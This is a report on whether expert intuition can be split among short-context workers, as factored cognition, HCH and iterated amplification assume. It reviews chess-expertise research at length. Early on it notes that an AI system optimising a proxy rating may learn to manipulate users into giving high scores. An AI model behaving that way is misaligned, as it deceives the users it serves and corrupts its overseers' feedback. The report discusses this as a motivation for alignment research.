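# Expert Pattern Recognition and Whether It Can Be Divided Among Short-Context Workers

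## The proposal to divide thinking, and the objection from expert intuition

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people or machines can split hard thinking into small self-contained tasks, each solvable by a worker who does not know the whole. Several proposals for training trustworthy AI systems rest on it, and one of the main objections to it comes from the way experts find answers. *Intuition*, an essay from a series on factored cognition, quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who stated the objection on the AI Alignment Podcast. His example was the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who reportedly saw that the answer to a hard problem ought to be a continued fraction (a whole number plus a fraction whose denominator is again a whole number plus a fraction, and so on), asked himself which one, and had it. Shah said that this "does not sound very decomposable" and that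 cases like it would be the hard ones for the hypothesis.

The anecdote concerns a puzzle that the forum post *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* reproduces. The houses on a street are numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500, and the numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. The task is to find that house's number and n. Ramanujan's continued fraction solved the whole class of such problems at once. When a friend asked how he had done it, he replied that he had known what form the answer would take as soon as he heard the question. If there were intermediate steps, he did not report them, and it is hard to see what he could have handed out to assistants.

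### How the division would work

Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the project page of a research non-profit that studied the hypothesis, explains it with a thought experiment. A person with a computer and 15 minutes can look up facts, do calculations and weigh considerations, but cannot learn enough of an unfamiliar branch of physics to answer a technical question about supersymmetry. Suppose that person can hand out up to 100 tasks to equally able and motivated copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each but run so fast that their answers come back at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. If each assistant also has 100 assistants, and each of those has 100 more, the tree holds 1,010,101 workers. Thinking for no more than 15 minutes each, they put in about 250,000 hours in total, more than a century of full-time work for one person.

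Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, named the idealised version of this tree HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH answers a question the way a particular person would if that person could put subquestions to HCH. In another episode of the podcast, the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*, Shah calls this a "deliberation tree". Each copy of the person starts without knowing what the copy above it has been thinking. Its answer depends only on a short stretch of its own reasoning and the answers from the copies below it. The questions at the bottom of the tree are easy enough to answer directly.

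Nobody could run such a tree at full size, so *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes training a model to approximate it. The proposal is motivated by the lack of a reliable training signal for some tasks. A computer can score a game of Go, and people can label images, but no one can reliably grade an economic policy or a plan for managing a large computer network. Developers then use a measurable proxy such as user satisfaction, and a system that optimises the proxy hard enough may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

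Their alternative involves a human, H, and a model, X. In the amplification step, H receives a question and poses a subquestion, which X answers. They repeat this a fixed number of times, and H then composes an answer to the original question. The combined system of H and several copies of X is written $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$. In the distillation step, X learns to give the combined system's answers without using subquestions. The improved X then replaces the old one, and the cycle repeats. To reduce the work required of H, a second model learns to imitate H's choice of subquestions and final answers, and it generates most of the training data.

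One of the paper's test problems uses a table that sends each number from 1 to 64 to a number in the same range, with no two going to the same place. Suppose H is asked where 5 ends up after eight steps through the table. H asks one copy of X where 5 ends up after four steps and gets 17. H then asks another copy where 17 ends up after four steps, gets 40, and answers 40. Neither copy needs to know that the original question was about eight steps. In HCH the copies would split their questions in turn, down to single look-ups, which takes 15 workers for eight steps and 127 for 64. Training X on H's answers avoids the need for more workers as the number of steps grows. If X can manage only one step at first, H can manage two by calling X twice, and X can learn to do the same from H's answers. H can then manage four steps with two calls to the new X. After six such rounds, if each succeeds, X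 answers 64-step questions by itself.

Shah illustrates the same cycle with made-up scores. Distilling a human at capability level five produces a fast model at level four. The human and the model working together reach level eight, but slowly. Distillation turns that slow system into a fast model at level seven, and the cycle repeats at higher levels.

Christiano and colleagues trained models on five toy problems of this type, with a hand-written program in place of H. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained on correct answers. They needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. However, the splitting rules were known in advance, and the researchers say explicitly that the experiments do not address whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

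Distillation trains X only on the tree's answers, so X does not have to divide a problem the way H did. Christiano and colleagues expect that X may solve a task quite differently, with rules of thumb that treat the problem as a whole. The objection from intuition still matters, because X can only learn from answers the tree can produce. The scheme works only as long as several copies of X under H's direction do better than one copy alone. If a question requires an insight that no team of short-lived workers could reach, the combined system cannot produce a better answer for X to learn from.

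### Why the workers have so little time

Ought's workers have 15 minutes and those in Shah's interview have ten. One reason for such short turns is that a model learns to imitate people from many recorded samples, and ten years of one person's full-time work contain roughly 120,000 ten-minute samples but only one ten-year sample. Ought also says that the only concrete way it knows to turn deliberation into training data is to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts.

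The other reason to divide the thinking is that it makes the work easier to inspect. When each worker reads and returns only a little, an overseer can look at everything that went in and came out, and any bad result must come through steps that someone could have checked. A person who works on a problem for months builds up unrecorded habits and hunches. Short turns leave less of the thinking hidden, though a chain of reasonable-looking steps can still lead to a bad result.

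A limit on time and reading is different from a limit on knowledge. A language model's context is the text available to it during a task, such as the question, some notes, and the answers to its subquestions. Its weights are the numbers in the trained network that hold what it learned in training, and they are the same in every copy of the model. For a human worker, the nearest equivalents are the page on the desk and the worker's education. Factored cognition restricts the context. A geometry professor with ten minutes and a single paragraph to read has a very short context but still knows geometry.

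Shah's hardest example in the Future of Life Institute interview is a group of people who have never studied differential geometry and must solve the last problem in a textbook on it, with ten minutes each. None of them has time to read the book. Someone who had worked through the earlier chapters would have concepts and habits built up over hundreds of pages of exercises. The group has to replace these with messages short enough for a newcomer to absorb. Shah thought the task sounded "extremely hard", and pointed out that iterated amplification would face the same difficulty if it started from workers like these.

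### The recognition argument

*Intuition* proposes that people speak of intuition when they reach a result they cannot explain afterwards, and that the label tells us little about how they reached it. On this view, almost all thinking has hidden steps. A person who catches a ball does something that approximates Newtonian physics but has no access to the calculation. The essay borrows the phrase "cognitive library" for the operations a brain runs without conscious involvement. A professional chess player's library would contain many operations that go straight from an arrangement of pieces to an estimate of how promising it is, and Ramanujan's contained at least one that went straight from a problem to the form of its solution.

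A commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* similarly wrote that anyone who has spent hundreds or thousands of hours in one area of mathematics begins to see such connections very quickly, and that an experienced mathematician could plausibly place the street puzzle within a minute. On this account, the flash is an instance of recognition, in which the expert retrieves stored knowledge without deliberate search because features of the present situation match it. This stored knowledge is the expert's pattern library, which contains everything the expert can recognise in a domain, together with the moves, methods or judgements that each pattern brings to mind.

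Read this way, the objection does not depend on genius. It can start from any strong chess player or working mathematician, and it has four premises:

1. Expert discovery depends on recognising situations through very many learned patterns, and explicit reasoning cannot match it at tolerable cost.
2. Recognition needs the whole situation to meet the whole library.
3. No one can write the library down in a form that a worker without it could use in a short context.
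4. A learner can acquire the library only through long experience of its own.

Subworkers are people or models who each receive one small task, have little time or text to work with, and return a short answer. If they lack the library and all four premises hold, no number of them can reproduce expert discovery. The argument applies only to discovery. The Ramanujan post says that explicit verbal reasoning is enough to verify Ramanujan's results, most of which later mathematicians have confirmed, but expresses doubt that it could replicate the intuitions that produced them.

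Without the first premise, a big enough tree could reason its way to whatever the expert sees. The words "at tolerable cost" are important here, since a tree can always try more possibilities with a larger budget. Another commenter on the same post considered an AI theorem prover that reasons as Ramanujan did, and guessed that HCH would have to work out how the prover functions before it could reason in the same way. The commenter suspected that the budget for that could grow much faster than the prover's own. Chess offers the best measurements of how much experts rely on recognition and how much on calculation, so the next two sections cover what chess masters store and how well players and chess networks do with little or no look-ahead. A third section turns to mathematicians and comes back to the street puzzle.

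If the second premise is true, the tree cannot divide up recognition itself. Suppose each of 100 workers reports on a hundredth of the library, or on a small corner of the chessboard. If what matters is a relation between pieces on opposite sides of the board, a worker with one corner may have nothing to report. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a general version of this problem, writing that solving the parts of an interesting problem independently "can be much less efficient than considering the problem holistically". Their remark is about efficiency, whereas the premise is the stronger claim that recognition cannot be divided. "Cannot be divided" has several possible meanings, which need to be separated before anyone can test the premise. The two sections after the one on mathematicians distinguish these meanings and then test the premise.

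A worker without the library of patterns might still acquire what they need from it by reading. *Intuition* gives a reason to expect this to be difficult, because people are aware of only the results of these hidden operations, so an expert who wanted to dictate the operations would not know what to say. The library is also large, so even an expert who could describe every pattern perfectly would still have to get the relevant ones to a worker with ten minutes to read them. Textbooks, written rules and searchable collections of past cases are all attempts to get around these problems, and the section on writing the library down for others examines how far they succeed.

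The remaining possibility is to give the workers a library of their own. *Intuition* says that new operations of this kind usually come from talent and experience, and that the experience can be very long. It argues that the popular figure of 10,000 hours for mastery is probably not literally true, but that anything in that range is out of reach for these schemes. In ten-minute turns, 10,000 hours is 60,000 turns, and no worker in HCH remembers anyone else's. The essay says a tree could begin with an expert but could not add much to the library it started with. Unlike HCH, distillation can change what the workers know between turns, because it alters the weights that every later copy of the model will share. The fourth premise is therefore tested on what training can put into those weights.

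The conclusion can also be tested more directly by dividing real problems among workers and seeing what they solve. Researchers have done this with teams of AI agents and with people, including programmers who worked on a problem in relay, in ten-minute turns. Those experiments come last, before the report's conclusion.

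## What chess masters store: chunks, templates and their number

Much of what psychologists know about the patterns experts store goes back to a memory test that the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot described in 1946. De Groot wanted to know why grandmasters choose better moves than good amateurs. He found that strong and weaker players did not differ much in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked, but that the strong players spent their time on better moves.

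He also showed each player an unfamiliar position from a master game for 2 to 15 seconds, then asked the player to rebuild it from memory on another board. *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998), a comparison of theories of chess memory, reports that de Groot's grandmaster put 93% of the pieces on the right squares after 2 to 5 seconds, while his weakest player, roughly a class A amateur (a strong club player), barely managed half. After a few seconds, the strong players had also grasped the position's main strategic features and could see at least a reasonable move.

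### The copying task and the recall task

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tried to identify the units in which players remember a board. They took short-term memory to hold about five units, so they reasoned that a master who remembers 20 or more pieces after one look must fit four or five pieces into each. They called these units chunks. A chunk is a familiar group of elements, such as several pieces in a typical arrangement, that a person stores and recalls as one thing.

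Chase and Simon tested a master, a class A player and a beginner on positions from published games and on random boards, made by scattering the pieces of a real position over the squares. In the copying task, players could look at the position on a second board at any time. Chase and Simon assumed that players would pick up one chunk per glance. In the recall task, which came from de Groot, players saw the position for five seconds and then reconstructed it from memory. The researchers used videotape to measure the time between placing one piece and the next.

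When copying a position, the players rarely took more than two seconds between pieces from the same glance, but they averaged about three seconds when they looked back at the original in between. The recall task had no glances to separate the chunks, so Chase and Simon used a two-second pause as the boundary. To check this boundary, they recorded whether each piece attacked or defended the previous one, stood next to it, or shared its colour or type. In 23% of pairs from a single glance, the two pieces had the same colour and type, stood on neighbouring squares, and one defended the other, compared with 1.6% of pairs picked at random. Nearly all of these single-glance pairs were pawns in a chain. Pairs with a glance in between were much closer to random, and in the recall task, pairs placed more than two seconds apart differed from faster pairs in the same way. The pause therefore seems to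 mark a real division in what the players had stored.

On real positions, the scores after one five-second look followed playing strength:

| | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces correct, middle game (24–26 on the board) | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Pieces correct, endgame (12–15 on the board) | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Share correct, positions from a puzzle book | 81% | 49% | 33% |
| Pieces in the first chunk, middle game | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
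| Chunks recalled, middle game | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

On random boards the master did no better than the beginner, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real boards. So a better general memory cannot explain the master's scores. Memory for particular games explains little either, because he scored 83% on the four of the nine puzzle positions that he recognised within a second and 79% on the rest.

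Of the 77 chunks that the master recalled from middle-game and puzzle positions, 60 were pawn chains, castled kings (a king sheltering behind its pawns near a corner) or clusters of pieces of one colour. The master recalled more chunks than the beginner, but the numbers should have been about equal if strong players differ only in having larger chunks. Chase and Simon suspected that he was organising chunks into something larger, or filling in pieces from his general knowledge of such positions. They could not settle the question because they had only one player at each level.

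### How a position leads to a chunk

A large store of chunks is of little use in a five-minute game unless the player can find the right one quickly. In chunking theory, which Chase and Simon based on these results, the player finds it with a discrimination net, a branching series of tests on what the player sees. The net comes from EPAM (Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer), an earlier computer model of human memory.

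A castled position might have the white king on g1, pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and a knight on f3. The first test might be whether f2 holds a white pawn. If it does, the next might be whether g2 does, and so on along the branches until no tests remain. The player recognises the chunk stored at that point. If that chunk does not match the board, the player can add a test that distinguishes the two patterns, with a new branch for the new one.

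According to Gobet, each test in the theory takes about 10 milliseconds, and learning a new chunk takes about 8 seconds. If each yes-or-no test splits the remaining patterns evenly, 16 tests can separate 65,536 patterns, so a player could find one chunk among 50,000 in less than a fifth of a second.

Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin simulated the recall task in a 1973 program called MAPP, which used an EPAM net. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the program fixes on a prominent piece and sorts the pieces around it through the net. If they match a stored chunk, the program puts a label for the chunk into a short-term memory that holds seven labels. It then goes on to another piece, and stops when the memory is full or no prominent pieces are left. To rebuild the board, it uses the net again to turn each label back into pieces and squares.

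Chase and Simon also proposed that chunks help players choose moves. *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience to Become a Chess Master* (Chang and Lane, 2018) quotes their proposal that each familiar pattern works as the "if" half of a rule. When the player recognises the pattern, the "then" half brings an associated move to mind for consideration.

### The estimate of 50,000 chunks

MAPP reproduced positions more accurately than class A players but less accurately than masters. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from its results to estimate that between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns would explain a grandmaster's recall. Later writers usually give a single figure of 50,000, as Gobet does in *Chunks*. Simon and Chase pointed out that a competent English speaker knows a similar number of words.

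Recall scores give only a rough estimate of the size of a library this large. In *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, Gobet and Simon (1996) trained a simplified version of CHREST, a successor to MAPP, on several thousand grandmaster positions. They tested its recall as its net grew to 70,000 nodes, the points at which it stores patterns. The score rose with the logarithm of the number of nodes, so going from 10,000 to 20,000 added about as many percentage points as going from 35,000 to 70,000. Near the top of the range, a small error in the recall score becomes an error of many thousands of chunks, so 50,000 is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate.

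Learning 50,000 chunks at 8 seconds each would take 400,000 seconds, or about 110 hours. According to Chang and Lane, Simon and Chase estimated that reaching master strength takes 10,000 to 50,000 hours of practice. By the theory's figures, storing the patterns would take roughly 1% of that time or less. Even if each chunk took ten separate 8-second steps to learn, the total would be only about 1,100 hours.

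Some of the remaining time must go into finding the patterns. Young players have no list of the 50,000 worth knowing, and many of the arrangements in any one game will be either already familiar or too rare to be worth storing. Gobet's explanation is that players also have to learn moves and plans, the links between these and the chunks, and larger structures called templates. Gobet and Simon suggest that one template may take hours to learn and that masters have several thousand. If a master had 3,000 and each took two hours, learning them would take 6,000 hours. This is the right order of magnitude, but both inputs are guesses. The long experience in the recognition argument's fourth premise would then involve very little memorising of patterns and consist mostly of learning what they are good for and how they fit together.

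### Whether a chunk belongs to particular squares

The psychologist Dennis Holding, who thought look-ahead search explained more of chess skill than recognition did, argued that as few as 2,500 chunks could account for the recall results. He suggested that players store the relations between pieces, not the squares they occupy, so one chunk could cover a formation on White's side, the same formation on Black's, and every copy shifted along the board.

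Gobet and Simon used mirrored positions to test whether 25 players stored only the relations between pieces. Swapping left and right preserves every attack and defence but moves the pieces to other squares, so it should not affect the recall of a player who stores only relations. Masters placed 77% of the pieces correctly when left and right were unchanged and 63% when they were swapped. Experts, the level between class A and master, dropped from 50% to 39%, and class A players from 35% to 28%. The average loss was about 10 percentage points. The CHREST program, which stored every chunk with its exact squares, lost 11 points.

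These results are strong evidence against chunks that ignore location. They are weaker evidence for the figure of 50,000, although Gobet and Simon conclude from them that it "is not excessive". Masters still remembered most of a mirrored board. Swapping White's side with Black's made no reliable difference to recall, and it lowered the program's score by only two points, because many formations are common on both sides. This part of the experiment therefore could not show whether players store separate chunks for the two colours. Gobet and Simon also allow that players may store some general relations alongside the specific patterns.

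They describe a related experiment by Pertti Saariluoma, who assembled boards from quarters of four different games. Players remembered these boards about as well as real positions, as long as each quarter stayed in its original corner. When Saariluoma instead rearranged the four quarters of a single position, recall fell close to the level for random boards. A player can evidently recognise what is in each corner even when the corners come from different games. This counts against the recognition argument's second premise, at least where the task is only to remember the pieces.

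### Fewer and larger chunks

Chase and Simon's players picked up real chess pieces, often several at a time, so the number a hand can hold may have limited the size of the chunks measured. In *Expert Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon (1998) repeated the two tasks with 26 players, who placed the pieces one by one on a computer screen. Masters recalled 92% of the pieces in game positions, experts 57% and class A players 32%. The masters' largest chunks averaged almost 17 pieces, whereas the median for the master in 1973 had been five. That master was also out of practice and in his mid-forties, which may have slowed him enough to split some chunks at the two-second boundary.

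To find out how much the equipment mattered, Gobet and Clarkson, in *Chunks in expert memory*, tested the same 12 players with a real board and on a screen. In the recall task, the masters' largest chunks averaged 7.5 pieces with the board and 14.8 on the screen. Players averaged up to 4.8 chunks per position with the board, but fewer than three on the screen. They recalled about the same share of the pieces either way.

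Hand size is a plausible explanation for the difference. But if the same people can remember equally well yet produce chunks twice as large, the two-second rule's results depend a good deal on the apparatus. On the screen, even unrated novices' largest chunks in game positions contained about six pieces. Players at all levels also produced chunks of four or more pieces on random boards, which contain few familiar patterns. Gobet and Simon suggest that players who recognise nothing sometimes improvise a description, such as three white pawns on a diagonal. If so, some groups that meet the two-second rule are not stored patterns.

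According to Gobet, a review of a dozen experiments found that masters keep a small advantage even when the pieces are arranged at random. After viewing a board for five seconds, masters placed an average of 5.5 pieces correctly, compared with 2.6 for players below class B. Most of the experiments had been too small to detect this difference reliably. Chunking theory can easily account for it, since masters know more patterns and are therefore more likely to recognize one that appears by chance.

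### Templates

The effects of distraction were harder for chunking theory to explain. If players hold a briefly seen position as a few labels in short-term memory, another task should push the labels out. Neil Charness made players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding the board, some of them while doing another task, and their scores fell by only 6 to 8%. Even looking for the best move in a different position barely lowered their scores. In other experiments, players saw several boards in a row, and most could recall up to four or five of them with some accuracy.

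Larger chunks would help, because a player could then keep one label for each board. But any exact arrangement of 15 pieces is rare, so a player who relied on recognising them would need to store far more than 50,000. Gobet and Simon's template theory avoids this by proposing that players store templates, which are large chunks with a fixed core, typically about a dozen pieces, and open slots for the details that vary. A template might hold the usual arrangement from a particular opening, with slots for the pieces whose squares tend to vary. A template with four slots and five common fillings for each would cover 625 positions.

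Filling a slot takes about a second or less, whereas learning a new chunk takes about eight. A master can therefore attach the details of a new board to something already in long-term memory, where distraction disrupts them less. The template also gives access to plans and typical moves. CHREST, which implements parts of the theory, reproduces the results with several boards well. Mirrored boards provide weaker support for the theory. Templates should be easier to recognise on normal boards, so the largest chunks should be bigger there. These chunks averaged 7.7 pieces on normal boards and 7.0 on boards with left and right swapped, a difference too small to be reliable.

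Masters can often name the type of position that a template represents. In work that Gobet and Simon cite, de Groot and Gobet found that masters who described a position afterwards mentioned the opening or the main plans, but almost never the small clusters of pieces that appear in recall experiments. De Groot and Gobet thought that masters might find these clusters too obvious to notice, or have no words for them. This gives some support to the claim in *Intuition* that people are aware of the results of recognition but not of its workings, though only for the small clusters.

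### Two rival accounts

Holding's own theory, SEEK (Search, Evaluation, Knowledge), does not use chunks. According to SEEK, masters remember the gist of a position as a set of familiar themes or as a variation on a known type, and they store much of their knowledge in words. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch instead proposed long-term working memory, in which experts use practice to build a retrieval structure, a fixed set of cues that lets them put new material straight into long-term memory. A chess player's retrieval structure would resemble a mental board with 64 squares, and the player could store each piece on its square.

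Random boards are a good test because the theories predict different results for them. Gobet argues that under SEEK, masters should have no advantage, because a random board is not a variation on anything they know. If they can store pieces in a 64-square framework, they should have a large advantage, because the framework would work for any arrangement. Researchers found a small advantage, as expected if masters rely on a collection of specific patterns.

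Each rival has a further problem. Under the framework, a player would have to absorb a piece every 160 milliseconds to take in a full board in five seconds, but the other memory experts Ericsson studied needed at least a second per item. SEEK's emphasis on words is hard to reconcile with an experiment by Robbins and colleagues, in which a verbal distraction barely affected recall of a position but a visual and spatial one cut it by more than two thirds.

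Gobet helped invent template theory, so his comparison is not neutral. The case against Ericsson and Kintsch also depends on how one reads them, because they say that experts can connect new material to patterns they already know. If players file whole patterns in the framework instead of single pieces, the small advantage on random boards no longer counts against the theory. Gobet accepts this, but points out that pattern recognition then explains most of the recall. SEEK is the only one of these theories that tries to do without a large store of specific patterns, and it fits the recall results worst.

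### Remembering a position and choosing a move

All of these theories draw mainly on tests of memory, but the recognition argument is about finding answers. Holding doubted that the chunks found in recall experiments could do much to suggest moves, since most were small and consisted largely of pawns. Gobet and Simon reply that a strong player can infer from the pawn structure where the other pieces belong, and that the larger templates also include plans.

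The most awkward result for chunking theory comes from an experiment that Holding and Robert Reynolds published in 1982. They tested players with Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength based on results against other rated players, between 1000 and 2200. The players saw random positions for a few seconds and later searched for the best move in them. Stronger players remembered the positions no better than weaker ones but found better moves. Their advantage does not seem to have come from familiar patterns in those positions.

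Gobet and Simon answer that players also recognise patterns in the positions they imagine while looking ahead. Even a random board may begin to contain something familiar a few moves into a line. If they are right, we cannot use memory for the starting position to measure how much recognition contributes to the choice of a move. Gobet and Simon also say that chess skill requires both recognising chunks and working through the consequences of possible moves. Their masters rebuilt 92% of a board, which showed that they had stored a great many patterns. But the masters did not have to choose a move, so the recall task could not show how good a move those patterns would have suggested.

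## Recognition against look-ahead, in players and in chess networks

De Groot is best known for his memory test, but most of his book is about how players choose a move. He showed each player a middle-game position, asked for the best move, and wrote down what the player said while thinking aloud. Researchers can use such a record to count the positions a player considered and measure how far ahead each line of moves went. Depth is usually given in plies, where one ply is a move by one side.

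De Groot had only five grandmasters and five experts whose records allow a close comparison. Holding objected that such small groups could easily fail to show a real difference. In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (1998), Gobet therefore analysed recordings of 48 Swiss players who had up to 30 minutes to think aloud about the same position. The table gives the averages from both studies.

| | De Groot: grandmasters | De Groot: experts | Swiss masters | Swiss experts | Swiss class A | Swiss class B |
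|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 5 | 5 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Quality of chosen move (0–5) | 4.8 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Minutes taken | 9.6 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 14.9 | 18.5 | 16.7 |
| Positions considered | 35 | 31 | 58 | 58 | 57 | 34 |
| Average depth (plies) | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Deepest line (plies) | 6.8 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |

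De Groot's grandmasters chose much better moves than his experts after about the same amount of search. In the Swiss study, average search depth rose by about 0.6 plies for every 200 rating points, but neither the number of positions searched nor the depth of the deepest line differed reliably between levels. The masters stood out more for their selectivity, considering half as many first moves as class A players and tending to keep working on one move instead of jumping between several. They also began analysing moves after about a minute, compared with about four minutes for class B players.

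The deepest line in the Swiss study, at 23 plies, came from a class A player. According to Gobet, this player could not judge the positions he was reaching, so he kept going until he arrived at a very simple endgame. A large pattern library can therefore increase search depth, because moves and whole sequences of moves come to mind quickly, or reduce it, because a player who can judge a position on sight does not need to play it out. So when a grandmaster looks no further ahead than an expert, we can't conclude that the two are equally good at search.

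Gobet also estimated how much of the stronger players' advantage the amount of search could explain. Rating accounted for 29% of the variation in the quality of the chosen moves. When he removed the effects of search depth and the number of positions searched, rating still accounted for 18%. Roughly 60% of the link between strength and good moves therefore came from something else. Gobet thinks this probably includes pattern recognition, but he did not measure it directly. The result would have been the same if stronger players had calculated more accurately without calculating more.

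### Harder positions and a simpler game

De Groot's position may have been too easy to reveal differences in search. Gobet notes that a player with enough knowledge could establish White's winning advantage without looking more than nine plies ahead. Campitelli and Gobet (2004), in *Adaptive expert decision making*, gave players complex positions instead. Search depth, search speed and the number of positions examined all increased strongly with skill, and the figures for strong masters were sometimes ten times higher than in earlier studies. When Campitelli and Gobet limited players to ten seconds per decision, the players behaved much as pattern-recognition theories predict. The researchers conclude that experts can rely on either search or pattern recognition and choose according to the task.

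The best players do not always search the most. In an experiment described by Gobet, Pertti Saariluoma gave players ten minutes to find a move in tactical positions. Masters rated around 2200 considered 52 positions on average, while an international master and a grandmaster considered 23. More recently, in *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli repeated de Groot's procedure with 22 players and two positions. Grandmasters and international masters searched faster than experts and class A players, and everyone searched much faster than the players in earlier studies. The results still supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

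All these counts depend on what players say aloud, and a player may consider positions without mentioning them. van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, avoided this problem by inferring depth from the moves people made. They used a simpler game, where two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. Their computer model scores a position by counting features such as unfinished rows, then searches ahead along the most promising lines. It also ignores some features at random, as an inattentive player might. The researchers adjusted the model until its choices matched each person's as closely as possible, then measured how far ahead it searched.

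Over five sessions, 30 newcomers to the game gained about 90 Elo points. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. The players did not get better at weighing features against one another. In a separate data set, 1,000 users of a mobile app also planned more deeply and overlooked fewer features as they gained experience, but they did get better at weighing features.

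Search can improve with practice, but more experienced players were also better at reconstructing the features that the model uses to judge a position. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that this better perception lets players evaluate positions faster and so look further ahead. If so, the gain in planning depends partly on recognition. The game also has few patterns to learn, and the researchers expect knowledge of features to matter more in chess. PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* describes a study of novice chess players at a university. Memory for real positions explained 35% of the differences in their ratings, while planning time did not predict rating.

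### Holding's case for search

Holding took the differences in depth as evidence against chunking theory. He argued that the theory credited strong players only with noticing better moves in the current position, and left out what they did next. He also objected that nobody had shown that a recognised pattern brings a move to mind.

Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, reply that chunking theory never left out search, because players keep recognising patterns in the positions they imagine. On this view, the theory should predict that strong players search deeper, and the surprise is that the differences are so small.

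On Holding's other objection, Gobet and Simon cite positions in which Saariluoma's players could force checkmate in two ways. Masters usually chose the familiar sequence even though the unfamiliar one was shorter. A player searching only for the quickest mate would have had no reason to prefer the longer sequence, so the familiar pattern must have influenced the choice.

Gobet has also written a model, SEARCH, that combines recognition, search and a mental picture of the board. His paper *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* reports that a version with 150,000 chunks, meant to approximate a grandmaster, draws 62% of the moves it considers from templates, 23% from smaller chunks and 15% from general rules of thumb. These percentages describe the model and not real grandmasters, but they show that players could search extensively and still depend on stored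 patterns for most of the moves they consider.

If Gobet and Simon are right, counting positions can't show which ability matters more, because a single position may involve both. Some researchers have therefore tried to limit search directly by studying games in which players have very little time.

### Playing with little time to search

While world champion, Garry Kasparov played several displays against four to eight strong opponents at once. If he had the usual three minutes or so per move to share among the boards, he could spend 22 to 45 seconds on each. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), Gobet and Simon found that he played only slightly below his tournament rating. They concluded that recognition contributes more than look-ahead to play at this level.

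With four later matches included, Kasparov's median performance was 2682, roughly 100 points below his normal strength. The loss is small for such a large cut in thinking time, but it would have moved him from first in the world to about tenth. A player 100 points stronger than an opponent can expect to score 64% against them. Kasparov's results also varied widely, with the middle half spread over about 200 points.

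Blitz chess is a more extreme test, with many more players. Each side has five minutes for the whole game, or 7.5 seconds per move over 40 moves. Bruce Burns, in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004), analysed three samples of blitz tournaments. He reasoned that if differences in skill come mainly from fast processes such as recognition, players who are strong in normal chess should also be strong in blitz. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings, although the players had less than 5% of the normal time. As Burns had predicted, blitz also narrowed the differences between players, and did so less among stronger players.

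However, the 81% reflects the order of the players, not how well they played. If everyone had played 300 points weaker in blitz, the correlation would have been just as high. The correlation could also be high because people who search well in three minutes also search well in seven seconds.

Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst measured the quality of top grandmasters' play by counting blunders. At six editions of a tournament in Monaco, the players had played rapid games, at less than 30 seconds per move, and blindfold games, at a similar speed but without sight of the board. Chabris and Hearst compared these with slower games between the same players, at about three minutes per move. A chess program counted a move as a blunder if it was at least one and a half pawns worse than the best move available. The players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games, 6.85 in rapid games and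 7.63 in blindfold games. At 40 moves per game, that is about one blunder every five games in slow play and one every three and a half to four in rapid play.

Chabris and Hearst considered the increase substantial and took it as evidence against giving recognition priority over search. Gobet replies that the players had less than a sixth of the time and made only 36% more blunders. He would expect a much larger increase if skill depended mainly on how many positions a player examined. He adds that strong players often lose through an accumulation of small errors, which a count of blunders misses. This also weakens his own argument, since the players may have made many more small errors in the rapid games. Neither side had figures for weaker players, which would help show whether an extra 1.8 blunders per 1,000 moves is a lot.

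These studies also rest on the assumption that players can't search much in a few seconds, which depends on how fast they search. The Swiss masters who thought aloud considered about five positions per minute. At that rate, a blitz player would consider less than one position per move, and Kasparov would have considered two to four in his displays. If the real rate is ten times higher, as some of Campitelli and Gobet's figures might suggest, the blitz player considers six positions and Kasparov 18 to 36. Six well-chosen positions could be enough to avoid a blunder. The time-pressure studies therefore show that strong players need very little search to play well, but they can't show how well anyone would play with none.

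### Chess programs that play without searching

A programmer can switch off search in a chess program completely, which no experimenter can do with a person. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network to play chess without search. They took positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a very strong program that does search, spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

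The largest network has 270 million parameters. Given a position and one legal move, it predicts Stockfish's estimate for that move. The program runs the network on every legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction. No part of the program explicitly works out how the opponent might reply.

This network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each of which required it to find every move in the solution. Only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have done this by recalling answers. Since Stockfish had searched each training position, the network's knowledge is in effect a compressed record of a large amount of search.

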